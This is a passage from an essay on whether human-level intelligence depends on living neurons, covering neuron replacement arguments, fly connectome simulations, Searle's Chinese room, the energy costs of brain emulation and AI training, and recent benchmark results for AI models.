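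A perfect replacement for a neuron may still be impossible. Cao argues that a neuron's output should include the changes it makes to itself, because they alter how it will respond later. A chip that perfectly replaced a neuron would therefore have to match years of growth and rewiring as well as its current spikes. She also points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computation.

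Intelligence can't require a perfect replacement for each neuron. Seth writes that the only seamless substitute for a biological neuron is another one, "and ideally, the same one". By that standard, a neuron from somebody else's brain would fail too, even though the other person can think with it. Neurons also constantly replace their own proteins, and healthy people lose some neurons as they age and can still reason.

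A crude substitute can support an ability that normally depends on thousands of cells. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve. A cochlear implant stimulates the nerve with about 20 electrodes, yet many deaf people with one can follow speech without reading lips. But hair cells only supply the brain with input, and the brain often needs months to adapt to the implant, so the implant's success is little evidence that chips could replace the cortex.

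### Metabolism as part of the function

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith argues that a silicon system wouldn't do everything a brain does. A brain and a computer can share functions such as learning and decision-making at a coarse level of description, but in finer detail they do different things. He therefore thinks people usually ask the wrong question about substrates when they ask whether a silicon system that did everything a brain does would lack a mind because of its material.

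Metabolism is the main reason living neurons keep changing through their own activity. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Its behaviour comes from networks of many small, partly redundant effects, so it keeps changing slightly as it operates. Engineers design computers so that running a program doesn't alter the machine's later behaviour unless somebody has programmed it to.

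Godfrey-Smith concludes that as chips replaced neurons, the person would behave more and more differently. He doesn't say how large the differences would be, and this matters a great deal for intelligence, because two people can differ in every movement and both play chess well. If the person with silicon neurons hesitated slightly longer before some words, the replacement would be imperfect but her intelligence would be intact, which would not be true if she could no longer learn.

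His own conclusion is about subjective experience. He accepts that a machine without a metabolism can genuinely perceive, remember and infer, and says that its processing "is not fake, but it's different". He also doesn't hold that particular chemical elements are essential. An artificial system could in principle have the fine-grained functions of a living one, but its makers would have to reproduce living activity, which ordinary AI and robotics projects don't try to do.

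The philosopher Alex Rosenberg disputes the connection between metabolism and experience. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (2018), he argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules. If metabolism does divide into fairly separate modules, engineers might be able to leave some of them out.

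### Which details matter for thinking?

The obvious reply to Cao and Seth is that a substitute needs only the properties of a neuron that matter for cognition. Chalmers similarly thinks that a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough to determine how a person would behave, and that a coarser one might be too. But this is a guess about biology, and neither side can settle it with thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips.

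Scientists can find out what the brain uses for thinking by removing or blocking parts of it and seeing whether thinking suffers. Drugs that block the NMDA receptor, for example, make it harder for people to form new memories, so human memory evidently uses that receptor. But this doesn't show that all memory requires it. Octopuses strengthen the synapses in their main learning area without it, and a laptop stores files without any receptors. To find out what a task requires, scientists also have to look at other systems that can do it.

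Seth describes a more general method. Physicists can often predict what a system will do at a large scale while ignoring its finer details, which is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. Researchers have developed ways to measure how far this holds for a particular system. If a scientist is predicting a brain region's activity from its previous activity, and measuring individual molecules would not improve the prediction, the higher level is "informationally closed". It is causally closed if altering the molecules would give no extra control over the region's activity. Engineers design computers to have both kinds of closure, but Seth thinks brains may partly or wholly lack them.

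These measures could show that a simple model of the brain leaves something out, but not whether the omission matters for intelligence. For example, a warm room may make someone think of one synonym instead of another. A model that ignored room temperature would then predict the wrong word, and strict closure would fail, but the model could still write just as well. Researchers would also have to check whether the lost details affect how well the system performs.

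### Imitating a single neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to find out how complicated a neuron's behaviour is. They fed many patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output from the same inputs, to the nearest millisecond.

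The preprint reports that accurately imitating a model of a cortical neuron took an artificial network with seven layers, and the version published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight. A single artificial neuron could do it if the cortical neuron only added up its inputs and fired above a threshold. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the network at roughly 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Most of the complexity came from the model's NMDA receptors, which make a dendrite respond disproportionately when several nearby synapses are active together. Without those receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

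The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on how accurate the imitation must be and, even more, on which features of the neuron's output it must match. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the imitation was almost as good with four layers as with seven. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that two layers could predict a pyramidal cell's output, but earlier work of that kind tried to match only the average firing rate. Matching each spike to the millisecond is much harder. How complicated a substitute has to be therefore depends on whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes or only their rate, and it may use timing in some places and rate in others.

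These results are evidence against treating one unit in an artificial network as equivalent to one cortical neuron, but not against silicon as a substrate, since the network that imitated the neuron ran on ordinary computers and contained no receptors. Another network, described in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, also reproduced the effects of NMDA receptors, including how two inputs that arrive close together can trigger a spike when neither would alone.

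The main limitation is that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a computer model of a neuron, not a living cell. That model was a simplification that received patterns of synaptic input and produced voltages and spikes. It didn't release nitric oxide, clear waste or grow new synapses, so the network's success doesn't show whether those things matter. ELSC also leaves open how much of a neuron's capacity the brain uses.

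### Fly brains built from wiring diagrams

Experiments on fruit flies give a better idea of which details a model can omit, because researchers can compare the models with living animals. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of about 127,000 neurons, built from a connectome, or map of the neurons and the synapses between them, of an adult fly's brain.

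The researchers' model neurons were extremely simple. Each one added up its inputs, gradually leaked charge and fired when its voltage reached a threshold. The strength of a connection depended on its number of synapses, and whether it excited or inhibited the next cell depended on its predicted neurotransmitter. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

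A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the proboscis. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons as well reduced the response, as it does in real flies. With the correct connection strengths, the sugar neurons activated the main motor neuron in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, the sugar neurons activated it in only one of 100. Much of this behaviour therefore depends on how the brain's neurons are connected.

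The researchers then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis when activated on their own, and tested the predictions by activating the neurons with light. The model found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm. This is a fairer measure than its overall accuracy of 95%, because most types have no effect and predicting no effect for every type would have scored 87%.

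The model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Phantom wouldn't trigger feeding, although earlier experiments had shown that it does. Phantom seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which otherwise suppresses the cells that drive the proboscis. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the other inhibitory neuron had no activity for Phantom to suppress.

The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea. The researchers suspected that Usnea uses a neuropeptide, a chemical signal that the model didn't include. When they disabled a gene in Usnea cells that is needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as they do when those cells are silent. This supports Cao's view that chemistry matters beyond simple excitation and inhibition, but only a modest version of it, because a programmer could add background activity and a neuropeptide to the simulation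 once somebody had measured their effects.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They knew how these neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds, so they used AI training methods to find values that let the network detect movement in videos. The model's neurons then behaved much like their real counterparts, in agreement with 26 earlier studies, although the researchers hadn't trained it on recordings of real neurons. The model left out most of the cells' chemistry, and it covers only one visual function.

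In a 2025 preprint, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese and colleagues extended these methods beyond the brain by simulating the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Steady input produced rhythmic signals to the leg muscles, and the researchers traced the rhythm to a core circuit of three neurons. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz et al., 2026) maps how touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head connect to the circuits that direct grooming to the spot touched. This map could provide the wiring for a simulation.

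A model of wiring and basic synaptic signals can predict much about a few of the fly's simpler behaviours without simulating metabolism. But a fly can feed, groom and walk without learning to, and these models don't show how it learns from experience or how hunger changes its priorities. Slower chemical signals probably matter more for learning and for changes in priorities. A method that predicts how a fly moves its proboscis may leave out much of what a human brain needs.

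### A simulated storm and a simulated sum

Even a complete simulation of a brain might not have a mind. The philosopher John Searle argued this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He said the same of a program that simulated the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, because it would copy the pattern of firing without the brain's "causal powers", his term for whatever in the brain produces understanding.

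Searle didn't think that only brains could have these powers. He allowed that Martians might understand things with brains made of different stuff, and that people might one day build a thinking machine out of other chemicals. He considered it an empirical question which materials would work, but he insisted that a machine would need the relevant powers and couldn't get them merely by running a program.

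Searle also grants that the people outside the room get correct answers to their questions, whether or not anyone inside understands them. If he is right, a computer could match everything people do with language and still lack human-like intelligence. His argument gives no reason to expect the computer's answers to be worse than a person's.

Searle pointed out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. According to Seth, a simulation of something is certain to be the thing itself only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation isn't sufficient for a storm, which consists partly of water and wind. But it is sufficient for adding 17 and 25, so an accurate enough simulation of someone adding them in her head would really add them and get 42.

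A computer simulating a storm can't produce rain, but it can produce a forecast that a farmer can use to decide when to harvest. Whether a computer can do a task depends on what the task is supposed to deliver. It can deliver a diagnosis, a proof or a plan, because someone can act on the result whatever produced it.

Cao objects to part of this reasoning. She says people confuse the output with the process when they argue, as they sometimes do, that problem-solving must be possible in many materials because "an answer is an answer", whether a machine speaks it or displays it on a screen. An answer can take many forms because the people who receive it can translate between them. For example, a chess program can announce its move aloud because a listener knows which piece to move. The variety of forms doesn't show that the process behind the answer could run on many materials.

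She is right about the process, but human-level intelligence is a matter of performance, and people rely on translation too. Someone playing chess by post relies on her opponent to move her pieces, but she still does her own thinking. Similarly, a loudspeaker could announce a program's moves, or a simple robot arm could make them, without adding any skill at chess.

Translation is harder when the task involves a body. A program may know how to comfort a frightened child, but it can't hold her without a body. Speed can matter too, because, as Cao notes elsewhere, what counts as a response often depends on its timing. A simulated tennis player can't return a serve if it needs an hour to work out how. A perfect simulation of a brain that ran a million times too slowly would match human performance at few tasks, even if all its answers were eventually right. But acting on the world in time doesn't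 require living cells.

### Copying a mind or matching what it does

An engineer who wanted to copy a particular person would have to reproduce anything that noticeably affects how that person thinks and behaves. That includes adenosine, because a faithful copy ought to get tired in the evening and perk up after coffee. It also includes the hormones that affect mood and the slow growth of synapses that lets someone change her mind over the years. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's arguments are strong here, because the more of a person's responses the copy has to match, the more of the brain's chemistry it has to reproduce, and few materials may be able to do this.

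An engineer who only wanted to match human performance could leave much of this out. A machine wouldn't need to get sleepy to do algebra, for example. It would still need some of the abilities that neurons provide, such as storing a great deal of information, combining many signals in ways more complicated than adding them up, learning from experience and responding quickly enough. Neurons do these things with receptors and diffusing molecules, but a machine that did them another way would still meet the requirements. Jurvetson makes the related point about method that building a new intelligence is easier than reverse-engineering an evolved one.

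Cao's doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of states that make up an ordinary mental life. She describes herself as agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the brain will matter for them. She cites artificial networks that recognise objects and sounds as relatively successful alternatives. McGrath and Russin (2024) go further and call deep learning models, artificial networks with many layers, the most plausible man-made realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far.

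Brains are entangled partly because evolution reuses the same cells for many purposes while keeping them all alive. A machine can use separate parts for memory, arithmetic and power, and engineers can repair it from outside. Someone could still argue that human-level intelligence covers so many abilities that any system with all of them would have to be nearly as entangled as a brain. Whether a machine with separate parts could do everything people can is an open question, but nitric oxide, adenosine and protective spikes don't show that it couldn't, because none of them is an example of a problem that only a living brain can solve.

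## Could energy and computing costs rule out other substrates in practice?

A machine with human-level intelligence might be possible in principle but need more electricity than anyone could supply. The brain uses an estimated 12 to 20 watts or so, less than many laptops draw under heavy load. Some philosophers think the brain is this efficient because of its material, and that no other material could do the same work with a practical amount of energy.

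The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that information processing depends on its material because it requires energy, which makes substrate independence implausible as a general claim. A Turing machine is an abstraction with unlimited tape and no energy needs, so theorems about it don't establish what a real machine would need. Real information processing takes energy, and the amount depends on the material. Energy also limits speed, which affects survival because an animal has to recognise predators in time to escape.

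Thagard's argument relies on a weak sense of "depends", in which one thing depends on another if changes in the second cause important changes in the first. A car journey depends on the engine in this sense, because diesel and electric cars differ in range and running costs, but both can reach the same town. Similarly, changing a mind's material would change how much energy it needs, but it doesn't follow that the new amount would be impossible to supply. Thagard accepts that AI remains possible, perhaps through engineering not based on how human minds work.

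He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some features of neurons, need much less power. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and runs on about 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion such neurons would need about 6 kilowatts, though each artificial neuron has only 256 inputs and a real neuron has thousands.

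### Rich enough to work, simple enough to build

Chirimuuta builds on Thagard's argument with a more precise test. In her terms, what a system can do is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything researchers have found that the system can do.

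She counts only the brain's cognitive abilities, so a machine can pass the test without being able to maintain a cell membrane. A mechanical calculating device passes because replacing its metal disc with a rigid plastic one wouldn't affect its calculations.

Cao thinks no description of the brain meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks meet the first but not the second, because they leave out the chemical signalling she describes and learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included all the relevant molecules might meet the second, but simulating it would take too much computation.

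There could still be a description between these extremes. Chirimuuta grants that neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail they can leave out, and she mentions a highly simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well. But she expects no adequate compromise, for evolutionary reasons.

### Evolution's energy budget

The human brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest. An animal that could process more information on the same amount of food would have had an advantage, and Chirimuuta argues that the only way to gain this efficiency is to exploit what the available materials already do. So most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that need little energy. Neurons use spikes, which need more energy, for precisely timed messages over longer distances.

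A system that could run in many materials can't make use of most of its material's physical properties, so those properties carry no information. It also has to keep them from interfering, as computers do when they use fans to remove heat. Chirimuuta argues that organisms could not have evolved with this much waste, and that evolution had no reason to separate the properties that matter for thinking from the rest. If the brain uses as many of its cells' properties as it can, a model would have to include most of them to account for what the brain does, and would then take too much energy or computing power to run on anything else.

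She claims that a medium-independent brain would have been far less efficient, so evolution is unlikely to have produced one, though she doesn't claim that brains are as efficient as possible. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware isn't feasible. The realistic routes would be synthetic biology or artificial life, but she thinks technical difficulties currently rule those out too.

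### Analogue and digital signals

Chirimuuta uses a comparison from Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) to explain why ignoring physical properties is wasteful. She illustrates it with a person who signals by moving a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position sends one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, each position sends four bits, because 16 is 2^4. But the observer is more likely to confuse two neighbouring angles than up and down.

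Electronic circuits involve a similar trade-off. An analogue circuit can add two numbers by joining two wires, because the currents combine, while a digital circuit needs a couple of hundred transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. But each extra bit of precision in an analogue circuit requires halving the noise, which takes about four times the power, because averaging reduces random noise only with the square root of the power used. A digital adder needs just one more stage like those it already has. Analogue circuits are therefore more efficient than digital ones only when low precision is enough.

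Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes analogue and digital computation, spreading information over many wires with moderate precision on each, and he thought the brain probably works this way. This complicates the claim in Chirimuuta's earlier blog post, *The case against medium independence* (2024), that medium independence is "in principle never the thrifty solution". A mixed system can save energy by restoring its signals to standard values from time to time, even though this discards some of the information the material could carry. Spikes do something similar, since a spike is about as strong at the end of a long fibre as at the beginning. The brain therefore seems to save energy partly by ignoring some physical details.

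Brains also have to keep working through fevers and missed meals, which would be difficult if every physical detail mattered. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, varying its neurons and the strength of their connections. Very different versions produced nearly the same rhythm. This shows that a circuit's function can survive large changes in its parts, though it doesn't show which details human thought could do without.

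Silicon also has useful physical properties. The cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals, handles sounds across 12 orders of magnitude in intensity using a few tens of microwatts. *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (Sarpeshkar, 1997) described an analogue electronic cochlea that covered six orders of magnitude. Artificial neural networks also suit analogue hardware because, as the electrical engineer Boris Murmann notes, they tolerate small errors and can sometimes run with four bits of precision or fewer.

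A machine that used such circuits might itself be practically medium dependent, because its efficiency would come from the peculiarities of its chips. Chirimuuta suggests this may already be true of deep learning, which is feasible only on specialised hardware. A machine could therefore do the same tasks as the brain by relying on the peculiarities of silicon, even if the brain depends on those of cells.

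### Drayson's defence of medium independence

According to *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), many philosophers hold that all computation is medium independent, because a computation is a formally defined procedure that many materials can carry out. On this view, any computations the brain performs are also medium independent.

Zoe Drayson defended this view in 2025 against critics who cite the brain's chemistry. She accepts that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, as electrical conductivity does in a computer. But the definition of a computation doesn't include any of those properties, so a computation in neurons is as medium independent as one in electronics.

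Chirimuuta replies that we have little reason to think the brain implements a formal system. People designed digital computers to do so, but the brain evolved without any such design goal. Neuroscientists do describe the brain with computational models, but a model may be abstract only because it leaves things out, as a railway map leaves out gradients that still affect the trains. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, separates this kind of abstraction from the mathematical kind.

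Chirimuuta adds that even if the brain does implement a formal system, that would be of little practical use if running it elsewhere took a data centre the size of Asia. Drayson's defence concerns what computation is, so it doesn't address how much energy and hardware a computation needs. Both could be right, since a computation might be possible in any material but practical in only one.

### The price of a copy

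Chirimuuta suggests that somebody estimate how much power a sufficiently detailed simulation would need, to find out whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or something closer to a law of nature. She doesn't give an estimate herself.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made rough estimates of the computation involved in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The supercomputer Frontier, the fastest in the world in 2022, performed about 5 × 10^10 operations per second for each watt it used. Dividing their estimates by that number gives the power each kind of simulation would need:

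| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Power at Frontier's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes in simple model neurons | 10^18 | 20 megawatts |
| Ion channels and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 200 gigawatts |
| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites as well | 10^25 | 200 terawatts |
| The behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 | 2 × 10^32 watts |

Frontier uses about 20 megawatts. The second simulation would take roughly 6% of the world's electricity, and the third would take about ten times humanity's total energy use. The fourth would need the power output of hundreds of thousands of suns. Actual requirements could be higher, since moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

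These figures support Chirimuuta if a copy must include the brain's chemistry in detail. Computers a thousand times as efficient would bring the third simulation down to 200 gigawatts, which is enormous but not physically absurd. The fourth would still need an impractical amount of energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, whatever the computer is made of. Even if each operation erased one bit using only that minimum energy, the fourth simulation would use over a billion times as much energy as humanity does.

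The disagreement is therefore largely about which level of detail in the table is enough. The fly simulations that predicted feeding behaviour used very simple neurons, like those in the first row, but the simulations didn't learn. Copying a human brain might be practical if adding a few slow chemical signals to such neurons were enough for human learning, but not if each synapse needed its own detailed chemistry, at least on digital computers like today's.

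### The price of performance

All of this concerns copying the brain. Chirimuuta's definition of human-like AGI requires such copying, along with consciousness and understanding. She concedes that artificial networks may have an "alien form" of intelligence, which leaves open how capable that intelligence could be. A system that doesn't imitate synapses doesn't need the energy and computation to simulate them. To rule out human-level performance on these grounds, someone would have to show that every way of doing the tasks takes too much energy or computation.

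Comparisons between brains and computers can overstate how much more energy computers need. Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 paper by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who write that a large computing cluster uses "up to six orders of magnitude more power" than the brain. They give figures of about 2 megawatts for the cluster and 17 watts for the brain, a ratio of about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude. Six would require a 17-megawatt cluster. The comparison is also between one brain and a whole cluster, which can work for many people at once.

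A fairer comparison would separate the energy used for learning from that used for each task. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years (roughly 175,000 hours). Developers of leading AI models rarely publish how much energy training took, but some publish enough to estimate it. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model it released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts each. At full power, those chips would have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or about as much as 6,000 brains use in 20 years.

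Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as Llama on many tests. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train it. If its chips also drew 700 watts each, they used about 2,000 megawatt-hours. Neither total includes energy for cooling, and DeepSeek's leaves out earlier experiments. More recent models may have used much more energy.

Once developers have trained a model, many copies can use what it learned, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If Llama answered 100 billion questions, its training would add about 0.2 watt-hours to the energy used for each answer. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds.

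| Activity | Energy | How long a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing up to the age of 20 (brain only) | 3.5 MWh | 20 years |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | about 2,000 MWh | 11,000 years |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | about 21,600 MWh | 123,000 years |
| Answering a median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Running a server with eight large AI chips for an hour | about 10 kWh | 500 hours |

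Many prompts are easy, but harder tasks can keep a model working for hours. The last row is a pessimistic case in which one task occupies a whole server that would normally handle many requests at once. In an hour, the server uses 10 kilowatt-hours, 500 times as much energy as a brain. That electricity costs about a dollar, though renting the server would cost more than powering it. An hour of skilled work costs more than a dollar in most countries.

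A substrate could need far more energy than the brain and still be practical. The human brain evolved with only the energy a forager could get from food. Engineers can draw on power stations, so they can use designs that evolution couldn't. Airlines fly people across the Pacific even though their planes use far more energy than birds do. A bar-tailed godwit can fly from Alaska to New Zealand on a few hundred grams of fat, while an airliner making the same journey burns tens of tonnes of fuel.

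Energy could still limit how many human-level machines there are. If each needed 10 kilowatts, a billion of them would need 10 terawatts, about three times the world's current electricity supply. Such a limit would matter a great deal to the economy, but a thousand of these machines would need only 10 megawatts.

### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

Another argument for infeasibility is that creating a human-level system would take too many computing steps. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that computers could finish only the smaller cases. For example, if a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n*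 steps, one of size 300 takes about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Their theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. An engineer gets examples of situations paired with human behaviour and has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations. If a random choice would be suitable 1% of the time, the program only has to do noticeably better than 1%.

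The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and knows that either a short program always gives the right answer or no short program does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. Under standard assumptions, finding out which is true is intractable.

Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, the first possibility would be true; otherwise, the second would be. The method would then quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it can't exist.

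Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof switches between two kinds of data. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, which is highly structured. When people play chess, for instance, their moves follow the rules. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them and therefore not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If AI-by-Learning also covers arbitrary data, the theorem shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

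Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would show that it is intractable to learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But neural networks were recognising them well by 2012.

Practical learning systems have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a structure that suits photographs. According to a summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and inductive biases amount to such assumptions. Nobody has proved that the right biases for human-level intelligence exist or that engineers could find them, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim otherwise.

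Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm and that human behaviour therefore includes arbitrary data. Human working memory is small, and people often need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning becomes easier if the examples include the written steps, but leaving out something essential may make the problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person.

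Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't show that living neurons have an advantage, because, as Chirimuuta notes, this kind of analysis gives the resources an algorithm needs in any medium. A dish of living neurons that had to learn human behaviour from the same examples would face the same difficulty. Children succeed partly because they inherit brains already suited to learning from other people, and engineers can build useful biases into machines too.

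### Do machines need a perfect model of the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that mathematics can't provide such models of complex systems.

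In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith show artificial general intelligence to be "practically—not logically—impossible" with current mathematical techniques. They argue that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of model, but he says they don't prove that no other type could exist. He also points out that the complexity experts they cite describe such systems as algorithmic and deny that they are incomprehensible.

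This answer wouldn't help an engineer if the practical obstacle were permanent, and Chirimuuta claims only practical impossibility. Rapaport's objection to the demand for perfection is stronger. People can't predict complex systems exactly either, but they still drive cars and hold conversations. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a proof that it would never crash. Human brains also vary, so there is no standard brain to emulate, and a machine only has to perform within the human range.

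The premise that engineers must emulate the brain is doubtful too. Chess programs beat every human player without predicting what any brain will do. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess, unlike general intelligence, has fixed rules. They treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argue that machines can't learn it from statistics because no adequate source of training data exists. Large language models are a test of that claim because they are trained on statistical patterns in text.

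## What do present AI systems show about intelligence on silicon?

Large language models run on silicon chips, so if one matched people across the range of cognitive tasks, it would show that human-level intelligence does not require neurons. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remarks and the doubts of several outside researchers.

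### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, so having read most of the internet should help little. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, launched it in March 2026 and reported that the best model at the time scored 0.5%. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

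The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The alternative uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense the record when it grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

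Critics say the higher score depends too much on the harness. That matters when comparing different companies' models, for which ARC Prize uses the standard harness, but hardly at all in a debate about substrates, because the harness runs on silicon too. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the version with memory may be the fairer comparison.

Two Stanford researchers quoted by Live Science, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different settings until it gets a high score. Among the changes that drew attention, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft announcement to 99.9% in the final one. ARC Prize lists both scores, for different amounts of reasoning. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six reasoning settings, so choosing the best setting made little difference.

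ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and Astra needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. Astra, using its memory features, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The comparison is demanding because it excludes people who didn't complete the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

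Astra runs on silicon, as did the systems that scored low in March. Better models and better memory made the difference, so the low scores did not mean that silicon can't support this kind of learning.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike a new job, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Astra scored 98% on it, according to Live Science. When the research organisation Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch has since corrected the set, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if those errors had made 42% of the original problems unsolvable,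 they would explain only part of the rise.

The test still leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Someone else chose each problem and knew that it had an answer. Research often consists of finding a question worth asking, or realizing after months of work that a question is hopeless.

In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim, and mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it will be very hard to argue that machines only repeat what people have written,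 though a person and a machine would share the credit.

### Tasks that take people days

The nonprofit METR tries to measure AI abilities on a human scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 40-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and it can't necessarily do everything a person could do in 40 hours.

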